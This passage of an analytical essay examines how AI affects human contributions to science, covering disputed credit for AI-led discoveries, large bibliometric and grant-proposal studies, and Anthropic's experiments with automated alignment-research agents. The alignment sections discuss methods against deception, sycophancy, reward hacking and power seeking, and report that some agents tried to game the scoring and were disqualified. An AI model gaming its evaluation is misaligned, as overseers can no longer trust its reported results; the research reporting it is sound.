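In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system's DNA has repeats that resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that researchers prompted about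 950 Claude agents to search a large DNA database, and that nobody yet knows what the system does.

People set up the search, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying that human scientists perform all the work in its laboratory. The dispute is over whether people outside the company also contributed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had not yet published its findings. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that the team had used Claude regularly for three years and had given it important findings about the enzymes. Mestre's question was whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or partly through the team's work.

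Anthropic answered that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude had not trained on users' inputs, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those inputs. The first point doesn't address Mestre's concern, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished. If the other two are correct, the Copenhagen team's conversations could not have reached the project through training or through Anthropic's biologists, and the most likely explanation is that two groups found the same thing independently.

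Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. An outside expert could check how much people guided it by reading the instructions the scientists gave the agents.

The case raises separate questions about who found the enzymes first, whether the Copenhagen findings helped Claude, and how much Anthropic's scientists directed the search. If Anthropic's account is right, the Copenhagen team may deserve recognition for an earlier discovery but did not contribute to this one. If its findings reached Claude, the team made a contribution that Anthropic left out. Either way, showing that people contributed less because of AI would require evidence that Anthropic's biologists, or others in the field, did less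 of the thinking than they would have without Claude.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Earlier human work plainly contributed to the second disputed result. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical basis for the modern description of the strong nuclear force, but for decades nobody could prove that its quantum version is well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved it. The company asked outside experts to verify the proof, explain it in readable form and check which earlier work it cited, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026).

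The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The five experts, led by the physicist David Gross, still had to check whether the definitions had their usual meanings in physics and mathematics. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The experts wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the earlier work the construction rests on "is not properly credited".

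The proof depends on earlier researchers' ideas even where it doesn't credit them. The experts contributed too, since without their tests nobody could have been sure that the computer had checked the right theorem. The AI did much of the work between those earlier ideas and the final tests.

A computer check can't settle such disputes. In *No. 025*, a newsletter on AI and scientific practice, Torres (2026) quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz on OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Holtz argues that the proof checker Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but not who deserves credit or whether the discovery process was fair. Mathematicians raised the possibility that private sessions with OpenAI's tools had influenced the company's results in that case too, and in another involving group theory.

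### How missing credit affects contributions

When human contributions go uncredited, crowding out can look worse than it is. Anyone who judges the human share of a project from a company's announcement will miss the earlier papers, unpublished findings and checking that it leaves out. A project that seems to need only "high-level direction" may depend on years of other people's work.

Missing credit could also cause real crowding out later. Scientists who fear losing a discovery may stop discussing unpublished work with AI, or choose topics that AI companies are unlikely to reach first. *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which protests a Caltech event where participants use language models on open mathematical problems, says that AI announcements harm the careers of mathematicians who are proving the same results. It also says mathematicians get no pay or credit for checking those results.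 The letter gives no figures on whether anyone has stopped contributing. Jo and Raghavan's experiment with bonuses for originality suggests that rewards can affect how much of their own work people put in, but a research career involves much larger rewards and many other motives.

Better records would help researchers tell whether people are doing less of the work or only getting less of the credit. A project could list who chose the question, which unpublished findings the AI had access to, what instructions people gave it and who checked the result. Researchers could then compare similar projects over time.

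## Records of scientific papers and grant proposals

Most experiments with AI last between a few minutes and a few weeks, and the participants usually have little to lose. Papers and grant applications come from people whose careers depend on them, and the records go back decades. They are also numerous enough to show a difference of a few per cent across a whole discipline. But nobody chose at random which scientists would use AI, so users and non-users may have differed from the start. A paper's text also doesn't show who had the idea. Bao and colleagues analysed 39 million abstracts but could not distinguish AI users from other scientists, which two other studies from 2026 try to do.

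### Forty-one million papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of using them. To find the papers that used AI, they trained BERT, a small language model, on titles and abstracts, first from eight AI journals and conferences and then from a larger set of outlets whose papers mostly looked like AI papers. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

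Scientists who had published AI papers produced 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who had not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also led their first project after an average of 7.33 years instead of 8.70. As a group, however, the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and the papers that cited them cited one another 22% less often.

Experts checked the classifier on 1,320 papers, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.875. This score combines precision P, the share of flagged papers that really used AI, with recall R, the share of real AI papers that the classifier found:

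F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

That is a good score, but AI papers are so rare that even a low error rate matters. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary paper in 500, about 82,000 of the 310,957 flagged papers would be mistakes. The experts' check can't rule out errors on this scale. A random sample of 1,320 papers would contain only about ten AI papers, so the experts probably saw a higher proportion. Such errors would make the two groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the narrowing.

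### What counts as AI

These results mostly concern AI methods other than chat assistants. Large language models rank eighth among the 15 AI methods that the papers used most. The others include convolutional neural networks, which analyse images, and older statistical techniques such as principal component analysis and logistic regression. A radiologist who trains a neural network on scans counts as an AI user, but one who asks ChatGPT what to study counts as a non-user if the abstract doesn't mention it.

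Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and found the same patterns. But the classifier still detected AI use from a paper's title and abstract, so the repeated analysis doesn't test what happens when scientists develop ideas with a chatbot. The study is better evidence about which topics scientists work on when AI is one of their instruments.

### How the range of topics was calculated

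Hao and colleagues converted each paper's title and abstract into an embedding with SPECTER 2.0, a program designed for scientific texts. In each discipline, they drew 1,000 AI papers at random, averaged their embeddings to find the centre c, and measured the distance from c to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the embedding of paper i. They did the same for 1,000 other papers, repeated the procedure 1,000 times and compared the medians. Using samples of equal size matters because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusual paper.

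The measure depends only on the most distant paper in each sample, so Hao and colleagues also calculated the entropy of each group's distribution across topics. It was lower for AI papers in all six disciplines. When they divided the disciplines into more than 200 subfields, AI papers covered a narrower range in over 70% of them.

A harder problem is that the study compares AI papers with other papers instead of comparing science with AI to science without it. Any set of papers that share a family of methods, such as electron microscopy, will probably cover less ground than the rest of the field. The classifier and the embedding program also use the same titles and abstracts, so AI papers may look close together partly because the classifier picked them for their shared vocabulary. Hao and colleagues used nanotechnology papers as a comparison for citations, and the same comparison for range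 would show whether AI is unusual.

AI would narrow the range of science as a whole only if it drew scientists away from other topics, not if the AI papers were in addition to everything they would otherwise have published.

### What less engagement means

To calculate engagement, Hao and colleagues took all n papers that cite the same earlier paper and counted the citations k among them. Each pair can have at most one citation, from the later paper to the earlier one, so

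engagement = 2k / (n(n − 1))

Ten papers make 45 pairs. If citations link nine of these pairs, engagement is 20%, and a 22% drop would leave about seven linked pairs.

Hao and colleagues see this drop as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which many scientists work on a popular topic without building on one another's work. But the papers that cited an AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those that cited other papers. A useful tool would produce both results, because cancer researchers and geologists who cite the same image-recognition method have little reason to cite each other.

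They also found that the closest pairs of papers that didn't cite each other were 76.5% closer than the closest pairs that did, which they treat as evidence of overlapping research. But there were about ten times as many pairs without a citation, and the smallest distance in a larger set tends to be smaller by chance. Duplicate records of one paper could have the same effect, since a paper doesn't cite itself. SPECTER 2.0 is also a questionable tool for comparing the two kinds of pair, because it learned partly from citations and so tends to place papers that cite each other close together.

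### Fewer junior scientists on each team

AI papers had smaller teams, which is the finding closest to crowding out in the strict sense. They had an average of 1.99 junior authors (people who had not yet led a project), compared with 2.89 on other papers. The difference in established authors was smaller, with 3.58 on AI papers and 4.01 on others. AI may be doing work that teams used to give to junior scientists, such as analysing data. But computer-based projects may need fewer people than laboratory or clinical ones, with or without AI. Comparing projects from the same laboratory before and after it adopted AI would help separate these explanations.

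### Who adopts AI

Much of the career advantage probably reflects who becomes an AI user. Hao and colleagues count scientists as adopters if they have published an AI paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. Suppose each paper had a 0.75% chance of being an AI paper, whoever wrote it. A scientist with n papers would then count as an adopter with probability

1 − 0.9925ⁿ

which is 4% for someone with five papers and 31% for someone with fifty. Adopters would be more productive on average even if AI did nothing for them.

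To reduce this problem, Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who first used AI in their third year with 1,926 who had a similar number of early citations but never used it. By their tenth year, the adopters received 24% more citations annually. In a similar comparison of scientists with equal early productivity, adopters published 10% more papers. These advantages are respectable but far smaller than the 384% for citations and 202% for papers in the comparison of all scientists.

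Even the smaller figures may be too high. The comparison group contains only people who never published an AI paper in the years that followed, and people who published less had fewer chances to publish one. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI itself contributes to the advantage, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

Adoption also depends on the topic. Topics with more available data tended to have a larger share of AI papers, and this correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. Hao and colleagues estimated the amount of data by counting words such as "data" and "dataset" in titles and abstracts. AI papers tend to use these words anyway, so the correlation is partly circular. A topic's share of AI papers had almost no relation to how often its other papers were cited, or to whether funders favoured AI research on it.

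AI may draw scientists towards topics with plenty of data, or scientists who already worked on such topics may have adopted AI without changing topics. AI narrows what people study only in the first case. Hao and colleagues sorted papers into ten levels of data abundance and found that AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers at every level, so data abundance alone doesn't explain the difference. But this doesn't show that anyone changed topics. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same scientists before and after they adopted AI.

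It is also unclear how much the narrowing harms research. Subfields that covered a wider range of topics did not clearly have more citations per paper or more papers that changed the direction of later work. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that variety does no harm, but it is not evidence that variety helps.

### Grant proposals by the same scientists

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, come closer to following the same people. They studied applications to the two main US funders of academic science, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for medicine and the National Science Foundation (NSF) for most other fields. Two large universities gave them confidential access to every proposal for 2021 to 2025, about 4,100 to the NIH and 1,600 to the NSF, including those that failed. They also analysed about 131,000 public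 descriptions of projects the agencies had funded.

To measure how distinctive a proposal was, Qian and colleagues calculated the average distance between its abstract and all the abstracts that the same agency had funded in the previous year. They then ranked the proposals from each year on a scale from 0 to 100. Their statistical model relates this rank y to the estimated amount of AI wording α:

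y = βα + δ log(funding) + year + field + investigator + error

The investigator term gives each scientist a separate baseline, so the model can show whether a scientist's proposals are less distinctive when they contain more AI wording, regardless of how conventional that scientist usually is.

At both agencies, proposals and funded projects with more AI wording were less distinctive. Among funded projects, those with a lot of AI wording (the 75th percentile) ranked about five points lower than those with little (the 25th percentile) at the NSF, and about four points lower at the NIH. The comparison within individuals relies on fewer people than the total number of investigators, because someone with a single grant has no other grant to compare it with. Only 24% of investigators at the NSF and 21% at the NIH had more than one award, although about half or more of those in the confidential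 data had submitted several proposals.

These ranks show that proposals with more AI wording are closer to recent grants than proposals with less, but not whether the whole pool has narrowed. If every proposal became more conventional, the average rank would still be 50.

The comparison also can't rule out causes that change from one proposal to the next. A scientist who is short of time may choose a safe idea and also let a chatbot write the abstract. Qian and colleagues therefore describe their results as correlations within individuals, not as effects of AI.

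### How to detect AI wording

To detect AI use without asking applicants, Qian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 6,000 grant abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. For each agency, they compared how often each word appeared in the original and rewritten sentences. Words such as "crucial", "comprehensive" and "pivotal" were more common in the AI's versions, while plain words such as "develop" and "work" were more common in the originals.

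They then treated new abstracts as a mixture of the two kinds of writing. As a hypothetical example, suppose "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences and 9% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a new batch, the share of AI sentences α satisfies

0.02 = (1 − α) × 0.01 + α × 0.09

which gives α = 12.5%. The actual method uses many words at once and finds the α that makes the observed sentences most likely.

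The estimates for both agencies rose sharply from 2023. Individual abstracts formed two clusters, one near zero and one around 10–15%, or about one sentence in a ten-sentence abstract. Estimates from so little text are imprecise, though the results held when Qian and colleagues excluded short abstracts.

A high α doesn't mean the AI had the idea. Scientists who let a chatbot choose their topic but write every word themselves would score close to zero, while those who use it only to correct their English could score much higher. Some people may also hide their use of AI. As Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports, the NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be original work, which gives applicants a reason to remove telltale words. The NSF encourages disclosure but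 doesn't require it.

Another possible error comes from measuring AI wording and distinctiveness in the same abstract. People who write about conventional projects may use words such as "comprehensive" more often even without AI. A good check would be to look for the same relationship in proposals from 2021, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot. If it already existed then, AI can't explain it.

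Qian and colleagues also repeated the analysis with other models in place of GPT-3.5. The results were broadly similar with a Claude model and a Llama model, but with a Gemini model the relationship between AI wording and distinctiveness was no longer significant. They suggest that Gemini became available too late to match the tools that applicants used in 2023. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because by their own account the Claude model also became available too late, yet its results were broadly similar.

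### Changed ideas or changed wording

AI could make proposals look conventional just by making them sound alike. To test this, Qian and colleagues measured the distinctiveness of the 6,000 abstracts from 2021 before and after GPT-3.5 rewrote them. GPT-3.5 reduced each abstract to a list of points and then expanded the list into a new text, which should have changed the wording but not the ideas. The rewriting hardly changed average distinctiveness, which Qian and colleagues consider consistent with a change in the substance of proposals. The Northwestern Innovation Institute's *AI is changing who wins research grants* goes further, stating that "the convergence is happening at the level of ideas".

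The test makes a purely stylistic explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. It compared the rewritten abstracts with grants from 2020, which people wrote without chatbots. Many of the real proposals came later, when some of the previous year's grants already contained AI wording. Two abstracts that both sound like ChatGPT may look more similar to each other than to human writing. The test could not detect this effect, but comparing the rewritten abstracts with grants from 2024 would.

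A chatbot can also change what an abstract emphasises. It might present an unusual experiment as a contribution to a popular topic, or add a standard paragraph about its benefits to patients. The abstract would then resemble recent grants more closely in content as well as style, even if the planned research had not changed.

Another result from the study fits this explanation. Qian and colleagues measured how far each proposal was from the same scientist's proposals over the previous two years, and found no clear relationship between that distance and AI wording. If AI were leading scientists to abandon their own topics for more popular ones, one would expect their proposals to move further from their earlier work. The result suggests that AI affects how scientists present their projects more than which projects they choose, though it doesn't rule out smaller changes of direction.

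This study and the one by Hao and colleagues also depend on the same family of embedding models. Both studies varied the distance formula, and Hao and colleagues also compressed the embeddings, but these checks don't show whether a different model would rank the texts the same way. *Characterizing LLM scientific concept generation* finds only moderate rank correlations, from 0.38 to 0.67, between different embedding models' measurements of how close AI-written scientific concepts are to existing ones.

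### Why the agencies' results differ

At the NIH, proposals with a lot of AI wording were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than proposals with little, after the same adjustments. Funded projects with more AI wording also produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but no clear increase in papers among the 5% most cited in their field. At the NSF, Qian and colleagues found no significant relationship between AI wording and either funding or the number of papers.

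In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian speculates that NIH reviewers may prefer familiar projects that are easy to carry out, and that AI may help applicants present their work that way. This could explain why such proposals succeed. Reviewers can't have directly caused the proposals' lower distinctiveness, which was already present at submission, but applicants may have anticipated what reviewers would like.

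Reviewers might also respond to the language itself. Peng et al. (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, found that grant applications with more promotional words were more likely to win funding. AI overuses some of these words, including "innovative". Qian and colleagues removed 139 promotional words from their detector and got nearly the same estimates of AI wording, so the detector doesn't depend on them, but the words could still have influenced reviewers. To test whether promotional language explains the success, researchers would have to compare proposals with equal amounts of it.

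NIH and NSF fund different subjects, so Qian and colleagues also compared them within biomedical and clinical research. More AI wording was still associated with more papers from NIH projects, but with fewer from NSF projects. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) describes this check as also covering funding decisions, but Qian and colleagues' paper reports it only for publications. The difference in funding could therefore still reflect the subjects.

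### Private gains and shared losses

| | Scientists who use AI, or use more of it | Range of topics or distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, all scientists | 202% more papers and 384% more citations a year | 4.63% narrower |
| Hao and colleagues, similar early careers | 10% more papers and 24% more citations by year ten | – |
| Qian and colleagues, NIH | 4 percentage points more likely to win funding; 5% more papers | 4 ranks lower out of 100 |
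| Qian and colleagues, NSF | No clear difference | 5 ranks lower out of 100 |

Most of the private gain in the first row disappears when the scientists being compared had similar early careers, so the contrast between a large private gain and a small collective loss is smaller than it looks. The losses are also on different scales. A range that is 4.63% narrower doesn't mean 4.63% of topics have disappeared. As with the ten teams, how much either loss matters depends on whether a field needs one success or many.

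If AI does cause both the gains and the losses, scientists have good reason to use it even when the field would be better off if they didn't. Let g be what one scientist gains and L the resulting loss to a field of N scientists, shared equally. The scientist benefits if

g > L/N

while the field as a whole loses if L > g. Suppose that AI raises an applicant's chance of a $500,000 grant by four percentage points, which is worth $20,000 on average, and that the proposal's lower originality costs a field of 1,000 people $50,000. The applicant bears only $50 of that cost. This is the same dilemma that Doshi and Hauser described for writers.

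Competition for grants makes the problem worse. Better-written applications don't increase an agency's budget, so if everyone used AI to the same extent, the funding advantage would largely cancel out. The proposals would still be closer to what the agency had already funded, and anyone who stopped using AI would be at a disadvantage.

In the NSF results, applicants had no clear advantage from AI wording, yet many used it, so a better chance of funding can't be the only motive. Perhaps it saved them time. A funder that wants more variety could reserve part of its budget for good proposals that are unlike its recent grants. This would change the incentives, much as Jo and Raghavan did with their bonus for originality.

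## Alignment research carried out by AI agents

Papers and grant proposals rarely show which ideas came from a person and which from an AI. Projects run by AI agents are easier to study, because researchers can log every proposal and give some agents more human guidance than others. Two projects at Anthropic did this in 2026 for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In both, agents based on Claude, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers, proposed methods, ran the experiments and analysed the results. People chose the problems and how to score the work, and in some runs they suggested research directions.

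### Weak-to-strong supervision

The first project, from April 2026, was on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. This setup is a small-scale version of a problem people may later face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The stronger model can outperform its teacher if training brings out what it already knows instead of teaching it the teacher's mistakes.

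Researchers score a method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and c is its accuracy after learning from correct answers. The PGR is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after learning from correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 65% then has a PGR of 0.25.

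The PGR is only informative when the gap is wide. A one-percentage-point error in measuring the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.5 when the gap is two points.

### Nine agents and two researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used two small open models from the Qwen family, one as the teacher and the other as the student. The student had about eight times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as the teacher. Both models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better.

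Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. Each had its own computing environment, where it could train models and send its predictions to a server for scoring, and all nine shared findings and code through a forum. After five days, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

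This is a remarkable result, but the comparison with people is loose. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning other people's methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' code. So 0.23 is a fair measure of how well the older methods worked, but it doesn't show what two people could have invented in the same time. The agents could also request as many scores as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from picking the best of many attempts.

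### Other datasets and a production model

To see whether the methods worked on other tasks, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to checking mathematical answers and computer code. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the project, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

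Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. The full write-up identifies the method as one with a PGR of 0.78, not the winning method, which reached 0.97. Anthropic's summary, however, calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports the result as the winning method failing in production. The method they tried estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct by combining the label with the strong model's own preferences. In production those preferences were too weak to correct many labels, perhaps because the researchers measured them in only one simple way. Nobody has reported how the 0.97 method would do at that scale.

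The task was also unusually easy to automate because it had a single numerical score. Much alignment research, by contrast, consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which are hard to supervise, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

### The same prompt or different directions

Wen and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment to test whether the agents needed help to explore widely. In one version, each of the nine agents got its own deliberately vague research direction, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's inner workings) or giving some training examples more weight than others. In the other version, all nine started from the same prompt.

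Claude then sorted every proposal into one of eleven families of methods, including self-training (where a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering, combining several models, and a category for everything else. At each step, Wen and colleagues calculated the Shannon entropy of the families the active agents were working on and plotted it against total hours worked. The entropy falls as agents crowd into fewer families.

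The agents without separate directions soon converged on a few families, particularly self-training. This entropy collapse is greater than one would expect by chance, since nine agents each picking one of eleven families at random would cover about six. The agents with separate directions stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

According to Anthropic's summary, the team without directions scored almost three times the human baseline of 0.23, or a little under 0.69, while the team with directions scored 0.97. A short list of vague suggestions was associated with a gain of at least 0.28, although the agents comfortably beat the human researchers without it.

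Some of the fall in entropy could be an artefact, because agents stopped at different times and fewer agents can cover fewer families. The highest possible entropy is 3.17 bits with nine agents and 2.32 with five. Wen and colleagues left out the late stages with fewer than five agents, and this limit applies to both teams, so the artefact is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them.

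A more serious weakness is that each version had only one team of nine. Agents in a team read one another's results, so one agent's early success can draw the other eight to the same method. Wen and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the entropy by resampling individual agents, but this can't measure how differently a second team would have behaved. If the team without directions settled on self-training because of a chance early success, another team might have settled on something better.

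It is also unclear why the directions helped. They spread the agents out, but also told the agents which kinds of method experts thought worth trying. A useful control would give every agent the complete list and let it choose. If that team did as well as the one with assigned directions, the information in the list would matter more than the spread. If the agents all turned to self-training anyway, assigning the directions would matter more.

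The experiment also doesn't show that the directions had to come from people. GPT-4o produced more varied product ideas when Terwiesch and colleagues gave it random constraints, and something similar might work for research agents. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of ideas in advance, but the agents made much slower progress with it. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few approaches, again including self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only reduced the skew. However, these were specific ideas rather than vague directions, and many that sounded sensible failed. The slower progress could have come from committing to detailed plans too early, rather than from Claude having written them.

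### Where human guidance got in the way

Giving the agents a starting point worked better than prescribing how they should work. During development, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which an agent proposed ideas, planned, wrote code, ran a quick test, trained the model in full, analysed the results and began again. Agents with this workflow did worse than agents without one. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, an agent following the workflow went on to full training, whereas an agent without it would first run a small experiment and drop the idea if the assumption was false.

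This finding comes from development logs. Wen and colleagues say they saw the pattern in many runs but did not test it at full scale, and give no scores for it. The finding may depend on the model, since a less capable agent could need the structure that held Claude Opus 4.6 back.

The researchers were also poor at predicting which directions would work. They write that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, but they don't say how many or whether they had recorded their expectations beforehand. One of the stranger successes, which they call overlap density, selects training examples by checking whether the teacher's labels fit the strong model's internal representations of the texts. It checks, for instance, whether texts with similar representations have the same label. The method keeps the half of the examples that fit best and trains the student on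 those. It reached a PGR of 0.75, more than three times the human baseline.

These results are compatible with the benefit from giving agents separate research directions, because someone can write a list that spreads agents out without knowing which directions will succeed. The worse people are at predicting which will succeed, the more reason they have to let agents try every direction on the list instead of dropping those that look unpromising.

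A mechanical rule could also keep the agents spread out, for example by sending more of them to neglected directions. Wen and colleagues are sceptical of rules that use only scores. If a training run fails because of a bad setting, such a rule may end work on the whole direction, while an agent that reads the training log can fix the setting and try again.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

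The second project tested human ideas more directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems common in language models, including deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They had about half an hour to train a small model with each method they proposed, and a separate program scored the result.

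A method's score on each benchmark (a standard test) was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of three to five of these shares (the nth root of the product of n shares), which stops an agent from neglecting a difficult benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

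The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For every problem, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal as long as the concept was their own. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems,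 after 6.4 hours on average.

The agents could see their scores and try again, and made roughly 150 attempts per problem, while the human researchers submitted about four ideas for each without that feedback. The extra attempts alone give the agents a big advantage. If every attempt came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would on average be 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four only 1.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both differences and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

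On deception, the agents' lead over humans depends heavily on which human ideas are used for comparison. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. It also describes the agents' best method as only 20% better than the best human proposal. If so, the best researcher closed between 60% and just over 70% of the gap in a single attempt.

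A chance to revise might have helped people most with limiting side effects. Chen and colleagues scored a method zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and on three of the seven problems no human idea both passed that check and scored above zero. The check was fairly loose, since a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as clear. The agents' winning methods reduced the models' ability to follow instructions on all ten problems, and on five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The agents could find out what would pass through repeated attempts, while a researcher with one attempt had to guess.

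In both projects, some agents tried to game the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they caught.

### Human ideas as starting points

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they start from a researcher's idea. In each of 30 runs, the agents started with one of the human ideas and had to implement and improve it before they could abandon it for something better. Another 30 runs started without one. The two sets reached similar scores. Giving five agents in a team different human ideas didn't help either.

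| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision | Seven alignment failures |
| Model behind the agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Human guidance | A vague direction for each agent | One specific idea to start from |
| Runs compared | One team with guidance, one without | 30 runs with guidance, 30 without |
| Shared summary of earlier research | No | Yes |
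| Effect of guidance on scores | Large improvement | No clear difference |

The August result deserves more weight because it comes from many more runs, but it doesn't contradict the April one. The guidance was different, and a specific idea can constrain an agent more than a vague direction would. The newer model may also have needed less help.

The August agents also got human ideas from published research. Before each search, four other agents surveyed the research on the problem and wrote a guide to each method they found. All the August agents read this survey, whether or not they were given a researcher's idea. As Chen and colleagues point out, their comparison therefore tests only whether it matters who sets the initial direction, not whether human ideas help.

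A small test suggests that the published ideas mattered. On sycophancy, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap when they had the survey and 20.7% when they didn't. Removing the forum where they shared results lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%. But each figure comes from a single run, and the two runs with the full setup, at 29.4% and 23.3%, differ by about as much as the drop from removing the forum.

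### Convergence on published methods

Relying on the literature may also have narrowed the agents' search. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, where a model tries to gain advantages it doesn't need, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

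This looks like anchoring on a very large scale, with human publications supplying the first idea the agents saw. It is almost the reverse of crowding out, since a few researchers' work guided hundreds of proposals while other approaches got hardly any attention. The agents did develop the technique further. Some used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals as it writes, to produce better training examples. A count of techniques includes all these variations under one approach.

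On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the agents switched from imitating good answers to preference optimisation once it scored better. A sensible search should produce some convergence, because agents that share their results should move towards what works. Across the ten problems, the variety of methods declined only slightly while scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues found no relationship between how widely agents explored and how well they did.

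The agents in that finding searched in their usual way, so Chen and colleagues also forced two agents to be more original. A language model rated each proposal's novelty, and the agent could go ahead only with proposals that scored high enough.

| Novelty of the ideas, as rated by a language model | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Agents' winning method, ordinary search | 39 | 42 |
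| Agents' winning method, novelty required | 64 | 66 |

The more original methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In Petri, a test in which another AI makes up new situations to provoke bad behaviour, the more original method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Because there was only one extra agent per problem, these results show only that requiring novelty can lead to good methods the agents would otherwise have missed.

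A language model rated the experienced researchers' ideas no more novel than the agents' ordinary ones. But the researchers had been asked for methods that would score well, and with eight hours and one attempt, they had good reason to choose something reliable. The result is therefore weak evidence of how original they would be if originality were the aim.

Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to a laboratory's real work. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten problems together in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set closed 65% of the gap in Petri. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This result is more encouraging for production models than the one in April, though the full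 training also covers problems outside these ten.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

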